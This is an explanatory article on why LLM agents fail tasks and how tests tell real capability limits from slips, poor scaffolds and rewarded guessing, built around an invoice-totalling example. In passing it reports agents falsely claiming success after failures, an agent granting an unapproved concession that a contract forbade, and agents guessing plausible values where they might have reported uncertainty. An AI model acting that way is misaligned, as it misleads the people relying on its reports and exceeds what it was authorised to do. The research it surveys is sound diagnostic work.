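# Capability failures in LLM agents: why models fail tasks beyond their ability, when tests catch it, and which fixes can be checked

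## What a capability failure is and how agents are tested

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task over several steps, calling tools and reading their results. Businesses use agents to write software, handle customer requests, query databases and process documents. A capability failure is an error an agent makes because its model, as set up, cannot reliably do what the task requires. The task may require longer reasoning than the model can complete without a mistake, a stricter output format than it can reliably follow, or specialist knowledge it lacks. Often the agent gives the wrong answer without any sign of doubt (a confident error), and people discover the mistake only after they have acted on the answer.

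### How an agent works

Every agent is built around a language model, which produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that the software stores as an integer. In each run of the network, called a forward pass, the model takes all the text so far and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. When a model does a sum without using a tool, it produces the answer digit by digit through this same procedure, without a separate calculator. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and this is also made of tokens.

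A loop turns the model into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt that contains instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the software executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message instead of a tool call. One user request can take hundreds of rounds. The prompt grows with each round, and it must fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call.

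An agent's scaffold is everything around the model: its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that combines them with the model, and other writers say "harness". Any test of an agent measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so the same model can do well in one product and badly in another.

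### Thirty invoices

Suppose a British building firm gives an agent 30 supplier invoices. The agent must add up the amounts before tax, work out the value added tax (VAT) that the firm owes its suppliers, and return the result as JSON, a text format that programs can read. The JSON must follow a fixed schema that specifies the fields and types the output must contain. For much of the building work that one VAT-registered firm does for another, a specialised tax rule requires the customer to account for the VAT directly to the tax authority and pay the supplier only the net price. The invoices total £48,260 before tax, including £14,000 for work under that rule, and the VAT rate is 20%.

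| Result | Net total | VAT due to suppliers | Total to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48260.00 | 6852.00 | 55112.00 |
| Reasoning error | 47020.00 | 6604.00 | 53624.00 |
| Format error | 48260.00 | 6852.00 | "£55,112.00" |
| Knowledge error | 48260.00 | 9652.00 | 57912.00 |

All three wrong results would pass a quick check. In the reasoning error, the agent added the invoices without a tool and skipped an ordinary one for £1,240. It then calculated the tax correctly on the wrong sum, so the figures are consistent, and only someone who adds up the invoices again will find the error. In the format error, the amounts are right, but the last is written as text with a pound sign and a comma, which a human reader would probably prefer, where the schema requires a number. The accounting program that receives it may reject the record or, if it was carelessly programmed, store a blank. In the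 knowledge error, the agent charged VAT on everything, which would be correct for most firms' invoices. The arithmetic and format are correct, but the firm overpays its suppliers by £2,800. The checker has to know the VAT rule to find this error, because redoing the sum would give the same result.

Real agents have made mistakes much like these. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of agents working with files and databases. One task was to count the customers in a table and compute their average age. Granite 4 Small, a modest model from IBM, read the table and estimated the figures instead of using its Python tool, and it failed in all 30 attempts that Roig read. On a related task it gave 305,460 when the right total was 920,968. In another run it left the closing brace off a tool call and failed to recover in 19 further attempts. It also filtered orders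 by their ID numbers when the question was about their amounts, which is a confusion about the data and only loosely resembles not knowing a tax rule. The models are from 2025 and well behind today's, so the records are better evidence of the kinds of errors agents make than of how often those errors now occur.

The agent's closing message makes a bad result look even more finished. In the loop that Bolin describes, this message signals that the agent's work is over and returns control to the user, but the basic loop has no step that compares the message with the facts. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often the message contradicts the facts in simulated customer service, where a database records what the agent did. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks, 47% on retail tasks and only 3% on telecom tasks. In the telecom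 tasks, the simulated customer could check the actual state independently, which may well explain the lower share, though Advani cautions that one such setting cannot establish the cause.

### Failures that only look like a lack of ability

A model-task mismatch is a gap between what a task demands and what a given model can do. Researchers dispute why these gaps arise, and measuring a task's demands is a separate problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. By this distinction, a single pass or failure does not establish whether a model has the capacity, so one failed run is not enough to show a mismatch.

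Some failures occur because a model uses an ability inconsistently. An invoice agent that finds the right total on Monday but skips an invoice on Tuesday, with the same files and prompt, can evidently add 30 numbers. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, treat such unstable performance as a robustness problem, separate from tasks on which a model fails decisively. In an example from Roig, Granite 4 Small kept guessing the names of database tables instead of looking them up, and succeeded in 13 of 30 attempts. With an explicit instruction to inspect the database's structure first, it succeeded in 30 of 30. The agent as first set up could not do the task reliably, but it is more useful to call this an unused ability, since an added instruction fixed the problem without a stronger model. Setting a model up so that it shows the ability it has is called elicitation.

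The border is a matter of degree, because it depends on what success rate counts as "reliably". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks into three groups by a model's probability of success: practically zero, a high-variance zone, and above a chosen threshold that counts as stable capability. A firm that pays suppliers from the agent's output would set that threshold near 100%. Somebody who wants a rough estimate of the month's spending might accept a much lower one, and the same agent would then have no capability failure.

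An ambiguous instruction can also defeat a capable model. If the firm asks for "the total" without saying whether it means before or after tax, a wrong answer is weak evidence about the agent's arithmetic. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this by removing or obscuring vital details in programming and database tasks and giving agents a tool for asking a simulated human. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to notice the gaps and ask, it solved 39.3%. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. The size of the drop is partly due to the design, since Trinh and colleagues selected tasks that top models could mostly solve with the details put back. Still, it shows that the models could do the work and failed because they didn't ask for the details they needed. Knowing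 when to ask is arguably an ability too, and training improved it in a smaller model, but more skill at databases would not have supplied the missing details.

Finally, a model may be able to do the task and be disposed to do something else. Researchers call such a tendency a propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. For a capability, the probability of success is

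σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's level of ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is a positive number for how sharply success changes around that difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and more ability always helps. In these terms a mismatch is the amount by which b exceeds θ. For a propensity there is a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and the probability is proportional to

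σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where θ now stands for the strength of the tendency. The product is high only between the limits, so too much of a tendency does as much harm as too little. Their illustration is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth $15 on average and is the best. A reckless system takes the long shot and an over-cautious one takes the $10, even if both can do the multiplication.

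*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's original Codex model, already described a model falling short of its own ability. It counted a model as capable of a task if, for example, prompting or a little further training could bring the ability out. By that standard, Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs.

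Recent evidence suggests that an agent's capability and disposition can vary separately. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) placed agents in simulated workplaces where the technical work was easy but dealing with colleagues was hard. Agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 61.3% of the checks for discretion and fairness. More reasoning cut failures to act by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%. A general index of model capability correlated only weakly with whether agents kept confidences (0.30, against 0.87 for the other checks). These checks don't measure disposition alone, though. In one task, an agent offered a customer airtime that a sales manager had not approved, although a contract in its files prohibited this. The agent may have been too eager, or it may not have taken in the contract.

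The invoice agent could fail in the same way. If one scan is illegible and the agent fills in a plausible amount instead of reporting the problem, the cause may be a tendency to finish the job.

### How a test scores an agent

A task suite is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure an agent. The simplest rule compares the agent's output with a reference answer. For the invoices, a short program would check that the JSON fits the schema and that the total is 55112.00.

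If the agent also enters the invoices in the firm's accounts, the suite should inspect the accounts too. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 business tasks around final-state checks of this kind. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the databases, and when the agent stops, a program checks what changed. Every check returns 0 or 1 and the score is their product, so one failed check fails the attempt. The agent may take any valid route, but it fails if it updates the wrong record or makes a change nobody asked for.

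The scoring rule can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. According to Anthropic, the graders rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after those faults were fixed and it was given a less restrictive scaffold. Britain's AI Security Institute reads the transcripts of its tests partly because bugs can make a pass rate understate what an agent can do. A reference solution, a known output that passes every check, at least shows that the task can be solved.

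A single run per task leaves chance in the result. With repeated runs, testers can report pass@k, the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, the probability that it succeeds in all k. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates both from ten runs of each task. If c of m runs succeed, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, the estimates are

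pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k).

An invoice agent that succeeds in 6 of 10 runs has a pass@3 of 97%, which is the estimated chance that at least one of three runs succeeds, and a pass^3 of 17%, which is the estimated chance that all three do. A buyer who saw only one of these numbers would be misled about the agent's reliability.

Current models solve far more tasks at least once than they solve every time. In the tests by Barres and colleagues, the best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, 68.2% on a single run and 50.0% in all three. Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times. The open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of tasks at least once and 10.93% every time, so its results varied between runs on more than three quarters of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of single attempts and solved 47.53% of tasks in all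 20. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would have solved almost none of them 20 times in a row. Its failures must therefore cluster on particular tasks, as we would expect if some tasks are beyond its ability and others are well within it.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a suite of coding tasks, treats pass@3 (at least one success in three tries) as a sign of capability and pass^3 (success in all three) as a sign of reliability. This is a reasonable first reading, but one success in several tries can be luck, especially on yes-or-no questions. Repeated failure is also ambiguous. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal, meaning that it solved each task either in all three tries or in none. That looks like a stable limit of ability, but a wrong reference answer would produce the same pattern. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails a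 task in every one of many trials, the task itself is usually at fault.

### Legible and illegible fixes

A fix is legible when people know which error it targets and a person or program can check its intermediate results. For the invoice agent's faulty addition, a legible fix is to have the model copy each invoice number and amount into a list and have a short program add up the amounts. A bookkeeper can compare the 30 lines with the invoices, and anyone can rerun the program. If the total is still wrong, the bookkeeper can use the list to find out whether an amount is missing or misread.

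An illegible fix for the same agent would be to train the model further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a passing score. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3.8-27B on their business tasks and raised its single-attempt pass rate from 51.7% to 60.8%. The gain was about 15 percentage points on a bank's internal IT support and 4 on retail, and an engineer cannot tell why by inspecting the new weights. Such training may remove more errors than the list and the program do, including errors nobody has identified. But the firm would have only the test score as evidence, and would have to trust that the test tasks resemble its own invoices.

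## Four explanations of why an agent fails a task

If the invoice agent overpays suppliers by £2,800, the firm has to decide whether to buy a stronger model, run the job twice or change the tools and instructions. The right choice depends on why the agent failed. Researchers offer four explanations. The model may lack an ability that the task requires. It may have the ability but make occasional mistakes, so longer tasks fail more often. The set-up around the model may prevent it from using an ability it has, or from using it well. Or training and grading may have taught the model to guess when it should admit that it does not know. A single failure can have several of these causes.

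### Missing ability

On this view, some tasks are beyond a given model however the prompt is worded. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for it in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They start with a proof that every language model must get something wrong. They list all possible models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then choose the correct answer to each input sᵢ so that it differs from the output of model hᵢ. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one input, whatever its size, training or prompt. The proof has little bearing on practical tasks such as handling invoices, because its "correct" answers are chosen to contradict the models, and nobody may ever ask those questions.

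Their argument about arbitrary facts is closer to everyday work. These facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot deduce them and must learn each one separately. Mohsin and colleagues argue that the training examples needed grow at least in proportion to the number of such facts, and that a finite model can store only a limited number. The list of building work covered by the special VAT rule is partly arbitrary in this way. A model that never learned the list cannot produce it, however the firm words the request, but it could look the list up if it has a search tool and recognises that it needs to search.

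If a model fails a task because it lacks the ability, it should fail nearly every time, under any wording that does not give away the answer. A stronger model should succeed, and so should the same model after suitable training. *TRACE*, a training system from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, is based on the premise that agents fail "because they lack specific capabilities". It identifies which capabilities an agent lacks and generates practice environments to teach them.

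Training often helps. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GLM 4.6 in a simulated company, which raised its pass rate on unseen tasks from 25.37% to 36.76%. We would expect such a gain if the model had lacked the ability to do some of the tasks before training. But training may also have made it more consistent at tasks it could already do some of the time, and we can't distinguish these explanations by comparing pass rates before and after training.

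### Slips

Suppose an agent carries out each step correctly with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single error ruins the result. Its chance of completing a task of n steps is then pⁿ. An agent that reads 99% of invoices correctly will get through 30 without an error 74% of the time, but through 300 only 5% of the time. Failing on the 300 therefore doesn't show that the agent can't read invoices.

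In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) observed the effect in simple games where a program can always compute the best moves. In one game, the agent had to delete items from a list, working from left to right, and could not undo a wrong deletion. As the games got longer, the success rate of Alibaba's Qwen3 models fell sharply. Even where it was almost zero, the models still chose a best move more than 60% of the time. That level of accuracy is far from mastery of the game, but it shows that a success rate can greatly understate the share of steps an agent gets right. Sinha and colleagues make a similar argument about execution over many steps.

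Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, makes the most direct case that many failures are slips. Lee analysed about 7,000 runs in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases. In 22.5% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Because the model and task were the same each time, Lee attributes the difference to randomness in token sampling. In the failed runs, agents drifted further from the set of tools used in most of the successful runs. This difference in drift was undetectable in the first half of the run, and one call to a tool outside that set made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to fall outside it too. Lee estimates that if a monitor restarted the third of runs that had strayed most by the three-quarter point, those runs would succeed 8.8 percentage points more often.

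The drift that Lee calls a cause of failure may instead be a symptom of an earlier mistake. For example, an agent may misread a file and then try unusual tools, in which case the misreading explains both the unusual calls and the failure. The difference was also small, at 0.06 on a scale from 0 (no overlap with the usual tools) to 1 (a perfect match).

Slips also can't easily account for the largest group in Lee's data, the 65.0% of pairings in which the model failed all three times. Some of these may still be slips, since a model with a 20% chance of success fails three times in a row about half the time. More runs would settle whether slips are the cause. If they are, some reruns should succeed with nothing changed, the errors should occur in different places, and the model should fail longer tasks more often.

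### A set-up that hides the ability

Models that solve hard mathematics problems still mishandle flight bookings, which a lack of intelligence does not easily explain. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aegis* that OpenAI's o3 beat its predecessor o1 by only 2–3 percentage points on customer service tasks. They recommend that developers improve the agent's environment before they pay for more training.

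Song, Su and colleagues tested this by changing the tools' responses while keeping the models and prompting methods the same. A tool that returned a shop's products now also returned them sorted by price. A tool that returned a flight booking now included whether the airline's rules allowed changes to it. A medical database that sent only part of a patient's records now reported how many records there were in total. Across five kinds of work, the average gain in success rate ranged from 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points. The gain was 11.8 points on the tasks they had studied when designing the changes and 7.0 on tasks they had set aside, so 7.0 is the better estimate for new tasks.

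Several of these changes do part of the task for the agent. If a tool reports that a customer cannot change a booking, the tool has applied the rule, and the agent's success isn't evidence that it could have done so itself. The medical change is better evidence of a hidden ability, because the only information it gave the agent was that there was more to read. With GPT-4.1, it removed all ten failures in which the agent had missed part of the records. The agent then failed four medical tasks in a new way, by reading so much that it ran out of tokens or turns.

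If a model failed consistently in one set-up and succeeded consistently in another that gave away no part of the answer, that would be the clearest sign that the first set-up was at fault. The earlier example of Granite 4 Small comes close, since the model became reliable once it was instructed to inspect the database first.

### Rewards for guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. An agent with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it should always guess. Mohsin and colleagues list this grading among the causes of fabricated answers, and Kalai and colleagues argue that training and evaluation both reward guessing. On this account, a model trained and selected by such scores learns to give a plausible answer whenever it is unsure, so users see confident errors.

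If agents fail because they guess when unsure, they should fill in missing details with plausible values instead of asking for them. Penalizing wrong answers should also turn many wrong answers into "I don't know" without adding many right ones. The agents in the previous section that rarely asked for missing details fit the first prediction, although they may not have noticed that anything was missing. Guessing does not explain why an agent was unsure in the first place, so one of the other causes is usually needed too.

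### Sorting failed runs by cause

Several groups have studied why agents fail by reading and sorting records of failed runs. For *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, gave models 150 customer support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61%. From the failures, the researchers derived five levels of ability: using tools, planning, adapting when a plan fails, keeping to the facts at hand, and common sense. Weak models failed mainly at the first two levels and strong models mainly at the last two.

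When Ritchie and colleagues asked Amazon's Nova 1 Pro, a weak model, for customers in the gold or platinum loyalty tiers who had urgent support tickets, it searched for the tickets of a customer whose ID was "gold". GPT-5, a stronger model, had to decide which tickets filed under "other" were returns. It found all the tickets but did not count one as a return. In that ticket, a parent wanted a refund because a child had used their card without permission. The parent mentioned that the package had already arrived, so the refund would involve a return.

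The order of the levels partly follows from the tasks themselves, because an agent that cannot search for a customer fails before it could misunderstand one. Ritchie and colleagues describe the pattern from their reading of the runs and leave counting the failures at each level for future work. Their labels also record where a run went wrong, but not why. GPT-5 may have been unable to draw the inference about the package, or it may have overlooked one ticket in a long list. Repeating the task would help distinguish these explanations.

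Their comparison of model generations is more informative about causes, because every model received the same instructions and tools. Amazon's score rose from 4% with Nova 1 Pro to 27% with Nova 2 Pro, and Google's from 19% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 40% with Gemini 3 Pro. Changing only the model made a large difference, whether by adding abilities or by reducing slips. Much newer models still score low on professional work. On a later spreadsheet test listed with Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.3%. These scores are not comparable with those from the simulated shop because the tasks are different.

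A larger study, *TRACE* (unrelated to the Stanford training system of the same name), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also sorts failures by ability. Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed around 10,000 runs by seven models on four sets of tasks. They distinguish failures in planning and acting, in monitoring progress, and in judging the outcome, and link each type to skills such as self-correction, keeping track of the current state, and following policy. Certain patterns recurred across models and tasks, so they are unlikely to be quirks of a single test. But because the scheme assigns every failure to a weak skill, it cannot test whether weak skills caused the failures.

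### Whether the system is to blame

The best-known study of this kind has encouraged the opposite conclusion. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined systems in which several agents divide up a task and send each other messages. They worked out their categories by reading 150 runs closely with expert annotators. The annotators' agreement was κ = 0.88, where

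κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

pₒ is the share of cases on which they agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven software frameworks. Cemri, Pan and colleagues found 14 kinds of failure and grouped them into three categories.

| Category in the final version | Share of failures | Examples |
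|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Disobeying the task, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's message |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, approving a wrong result |

Cemri, Pan and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough to remove all 14 kinds of failure, but this leaves open that better models could remove most of them. Many readers have nonetheless inferred from the study that most failures are not caused by the model. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for example, cites it to support a design that relies on redundancy and voting "rather than improving individual agent capabilities".

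The largest category's name in earlier versions, "specification issues", adds to the confusion because it sounds as if a developer wrote bad instructions. But more than half of the category consists of agents disobeying the task they had received (11.8% of all failures) or repeating steps they had already completed (15.7%). A better model might do both less often, though a developer can also cause repetition, for instance by writing software that drops the record of completed steps.

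Other studies suggest that the model matters a good deal even when the system is plainly at fault. The database in Surge AI's simulated shop stored a brand as "VortexLabs", but a customer wrote "Vortex Labs". Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models searched for the customer's spelling, found nothing and reported that the shop did not stock the graphics cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) measured the same effect with faulty documentation for agents' tools. The faults caused failures in 12% of runs with DeepSeek's model, 24% with Qwen and 30% with Claude Haiku. A developer could reduce these failures by correcting the documentation or choosing a better model.

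*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the failure categories of Cemri, Pan and colleagues to three newer models. Approving a wrong result was the failure that best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. It occurred in 66% of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% with Kimi K2 and 94% with GPT-OSS-120B. If the design of the system alone caused these failures, we would expect the figures to be closer together.

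The labels are also less reliable than the agreement of 0.88 suggests. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three people sort 536 failed runs into four categories adapted from the same scheme. Their agreement on the main category was 0.62, and a fourth person who reviewed the evidence changed the set of labels in 21% of cases. *MAESTRO* (2026) compared several language models as judges of the same failures and found that they, too, could attribute one failure to different causes.

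### Rules that a model knows and breaks

Song, Su and colleagues looked for the cause more directly, by locating the first step that went wrong in each of 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. They sorted the failures into six kinds: missing information in the environment, losing track of the current state, mishandling a tool's output, breaking a business rule, ignoring the user's instructions, and running out of turns or tokens. In the airline tasks, agents often broke the rules on who may change a booking, which depend on the time of purchase, the cabin and the customer's membership. Such errors made up 21% of GPT-4.1's airline failures and 50% of o3's.

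The models applied a rule correctly when they were given it without the surrounding material. An agent that had miscalculated an average handling time also got it right consistently when its prompt contained only the list of times. Song, Su and colleagues conclude that the errors are "not an intrinsic limitation of the LLM" and that other text in the prompt distracted the model.

This is good evidence that the models knew the rules and could do the arithmetic, so it counts against the simplest version of the missing-ability explanation. It supports the set-up explanation less firmly than Song, Su and colleagues suggest, because picking out a rule from a long, crowded prompt is also an ability, and real work requires it. A stronger model might handle the same prompt, in which case either a better model or a tidier prompt would solve the problem.

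Slips could also produce this result. Song, Su and colleagues chose steps that had already gone wrong once. If an agent makes a certain mistake one time in ten, a retest of that step will usually succeed, with or without the clutter. Showing that the clutter matters would require repeating the step many times with both the full and the short prompt and comparing the error rates.

Improving the tools gave mixed evidence that the set-up caused GPT-4.1's failures. On the 150 tasks used to design the changes, its errors in handling tool output fell from 14 to 6 after the tools took over sorting and calculation. Its rule violations stayed at 4, even though the tools now checked the rules. These numbers are small, and fixing one error can expose another later in the task. Still, they give little support to the idea that the set-up caused the rule violations.

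### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment could distinguish the four explanations by holding the task fixed and changing one thing at a time. For the VAT error, the firm would keep the same 30 invoices and the same verified answer, and run each version about 20 times. An agent with a 20% chance of success would fail all 20 runs only about 1% of the time, so 20 failures would suggest that its chance of success is lower than 20%.

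| The only change | Result to look for | Explanation it supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Some runs succeed | Slips | A lucky guess |
| Remove irrelevant text, add no information | More runs succeed | Set-up | The model copes poorly with long prompts |
| Start from a correct, half-finished run | More runs succeed | Slips | The only hard step was in the first half |
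| Use a stronger model in the same scaffold | Failure turns into success | Missing ability | The stronger model slips less or tolerates a poor set-up |
| Allow "I don't know" and penalise wrong answers | Wrong answers turn into abstentions | Guessing | The model has become too cautious |

The last column is the reason to make all the changes rather than just one. If the agent fails all 20 runs, still fails with a tidy prompt, and succeeds only with a stronger model, the most likely cause is that the model lacks the ability. Telling the agent the VAT rule would be a poor test of the set-up, because it would supply knowledge the model might lack.

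Rakhsha and colleagues ran part of such an experiment in their games. At each turn they gave the agent a perfect hint about what to do next, an exact description of the current state, or that description in place of the game's history. The most useful kind of help depended on the game and the model. Deleting the history helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but harmed those with 14 and 32 billion. Larger models gained more from the description of the state. So a diagnosis for one agent may be wrong for another, even on the same task. The models were small, and the games were artificial ones chosen because a program can compute the right move. Programs can rarely do that in office work.

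Luan and colleagues studied tasks closer to ordinary work, using web tasks that three multi-agent systems had failed. Their software replayed each failed run exactly up to a chosen step, gave the agent a targeted correction, and let it continue. One correction repaired 20.15% of the failures. Restarting from the beginning repaired at most 6.90% in up to three attempts, even when the system first reflected on its mistake or received criticism from another agent. The model ran at temperature zero, which makes its choices as predictable as possible, so a rerun was less likely to succeed by chance. Even so, about a third of plain reruns did not reproduce the original failure, and most of those must have failed in some other way. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for most of these failures. In the fifth that a correction repaired, the model could evidently finish the task once the correction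 pointed out the problem. The other tasks may be beyond the model's ability, or may have needed a better correction or more than one.

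## Do long tasks fail for lack of reasoning or through slips in execution?

An agent that totals 30 invoices correctly but gets the wrong total for 300 may have reached the limit of its reasoning, or it may have made one slip among hundreds of easy steps. Researchers debated this in 2025, mostly using puzzles and sums, because a program can check every step.

### What one forward pass can compute

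A language model processes text in layers. Each layer uses the results of the one before it, and the last produces the probabilities for the next token. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer text adds parallel work but no layers. When each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in a single forward pass. This limit is the model's serial depth.

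A chain of thought gets around the limit. When the model writes down an intermediate result, the next forward pass takes it as input at the first layer, so every token of reasoning adds another pass through all the layers. Suppose the invoice agent has to state the total of 30 amounts at once. The first digit depends on all 30, so the model must combine them in the pass that produces that digit. If it instead writes a running total after each invoice, each pass has to do at most part of one addition.

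Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all language models. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve. Such a circuit is a network of simple logic gates with the same number of layers however long the input is. If the model may write a number of reasoning tokens proportional to the input's length, it can imitate any machine with a finite number of internal states. If the number of tokens can grow as a polynomial in the input's length, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

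These results assume that the network stays the same size while inputs grow without limit, and that the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The results for chains of thought also require a small change to how the network rescales its internal values. Most computer scientists believe that circuits of fixed depth are strictly weaker than ordinary computers, but nobody has proved it. The theorems describe what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, which may be far more than a trained model has learned to do.

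A circuit of fixed depth can add a list of numbers, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, so in theory a model could total 30 invoices in one pass. In practice, when they asked models with up to a trillion parameters to look up and add numbers without any written reasoning, none could reliably handle more than six. They repeated the test with products of 2×2 matrices, which probably do need more depth as the list gets longer, and the models could not multiply even two. A fixed circuit can easily multiply two small matrices, so the theorem does not explain the failures in either test.

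### What models manage without a chain of thought

Models have slowly become better at answering without first reasoning in writing. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other fields, using prompts and output restrictions to prevent written reasoning. It measured each question's difficulty by the time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. It then fitted a curve to each model's results to find the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes. The figure has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days.

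The human times are the weakest part of this estimate. Nobody had timed people on many of the benchmarks, so Claude Opus 4.7 estimated those times. With only the measured times, the doubling time is 349 days, close to the main result, but the interval widens to between 166 and 1,883 days. Ward and colleagues also used a measure that needs no human times: the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini used in any successful attempt out of eight at a question. By that measure, GPT-5.5 can skip reasoning that takes o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time is 437 days. Models are improving by both measures, but the pace is uncertain.

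Three minutes of human work is also a loose measure of serial depth. Some of the questions test factual recall, and a person may spend three minutes working out something that the model remembers. Questions that chain several facts give a more direct measure. To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", the model has to recall that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-step questions, every model scored at about chance level.

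Greenblatt got these scores by adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to each question as filler. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored only 46% and 18%. Filler gives the model more positions at which to work in parallel, but it adds no serial depth because it contains none of the model's own intermediate results. The failures that filler removed must therefore have had a cause other than a lack of serial depth. Gemini's scores are also less certain than the others because its reasoning cannot be switched off completely. Greenblatt counted an answer as wrong whenever the service returned any reasoning, but there is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service showing it.

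In a second variant, Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt, so that Claude Opus 4.5 only had to look them up. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, the model answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-step questions. One forward pass is evidently deep enough for four lookups in a row. The other cause may be that recalling facts from the model's weights in the right order is harder than looking them up.

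Serial depth therefore limits agents mainly when their set-up makes them answer immediately. Most agents can write as much reasoning as they need, so their success depends on getting every step right.

### How errors add up

The previous section gave the chance of completing n steps as pⁿ, where p is the step accuracy. The same formula gives the longest task that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Sinha and colleagues call this its horizon length, H. At the horizon the chance of success is exactly s, so

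p^H = s.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives H · ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With s = 0.5, an agent with a step accuracy p of 0.99 has a horizon H of 69 steps, and one with 0.999 has a horizon of 693. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so a tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon ten times longer. On a test of short questions, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible. The "illusion" in the title of the paper by Sinha and colleagues is this appearance that progress is levelling off, when it can still greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish.

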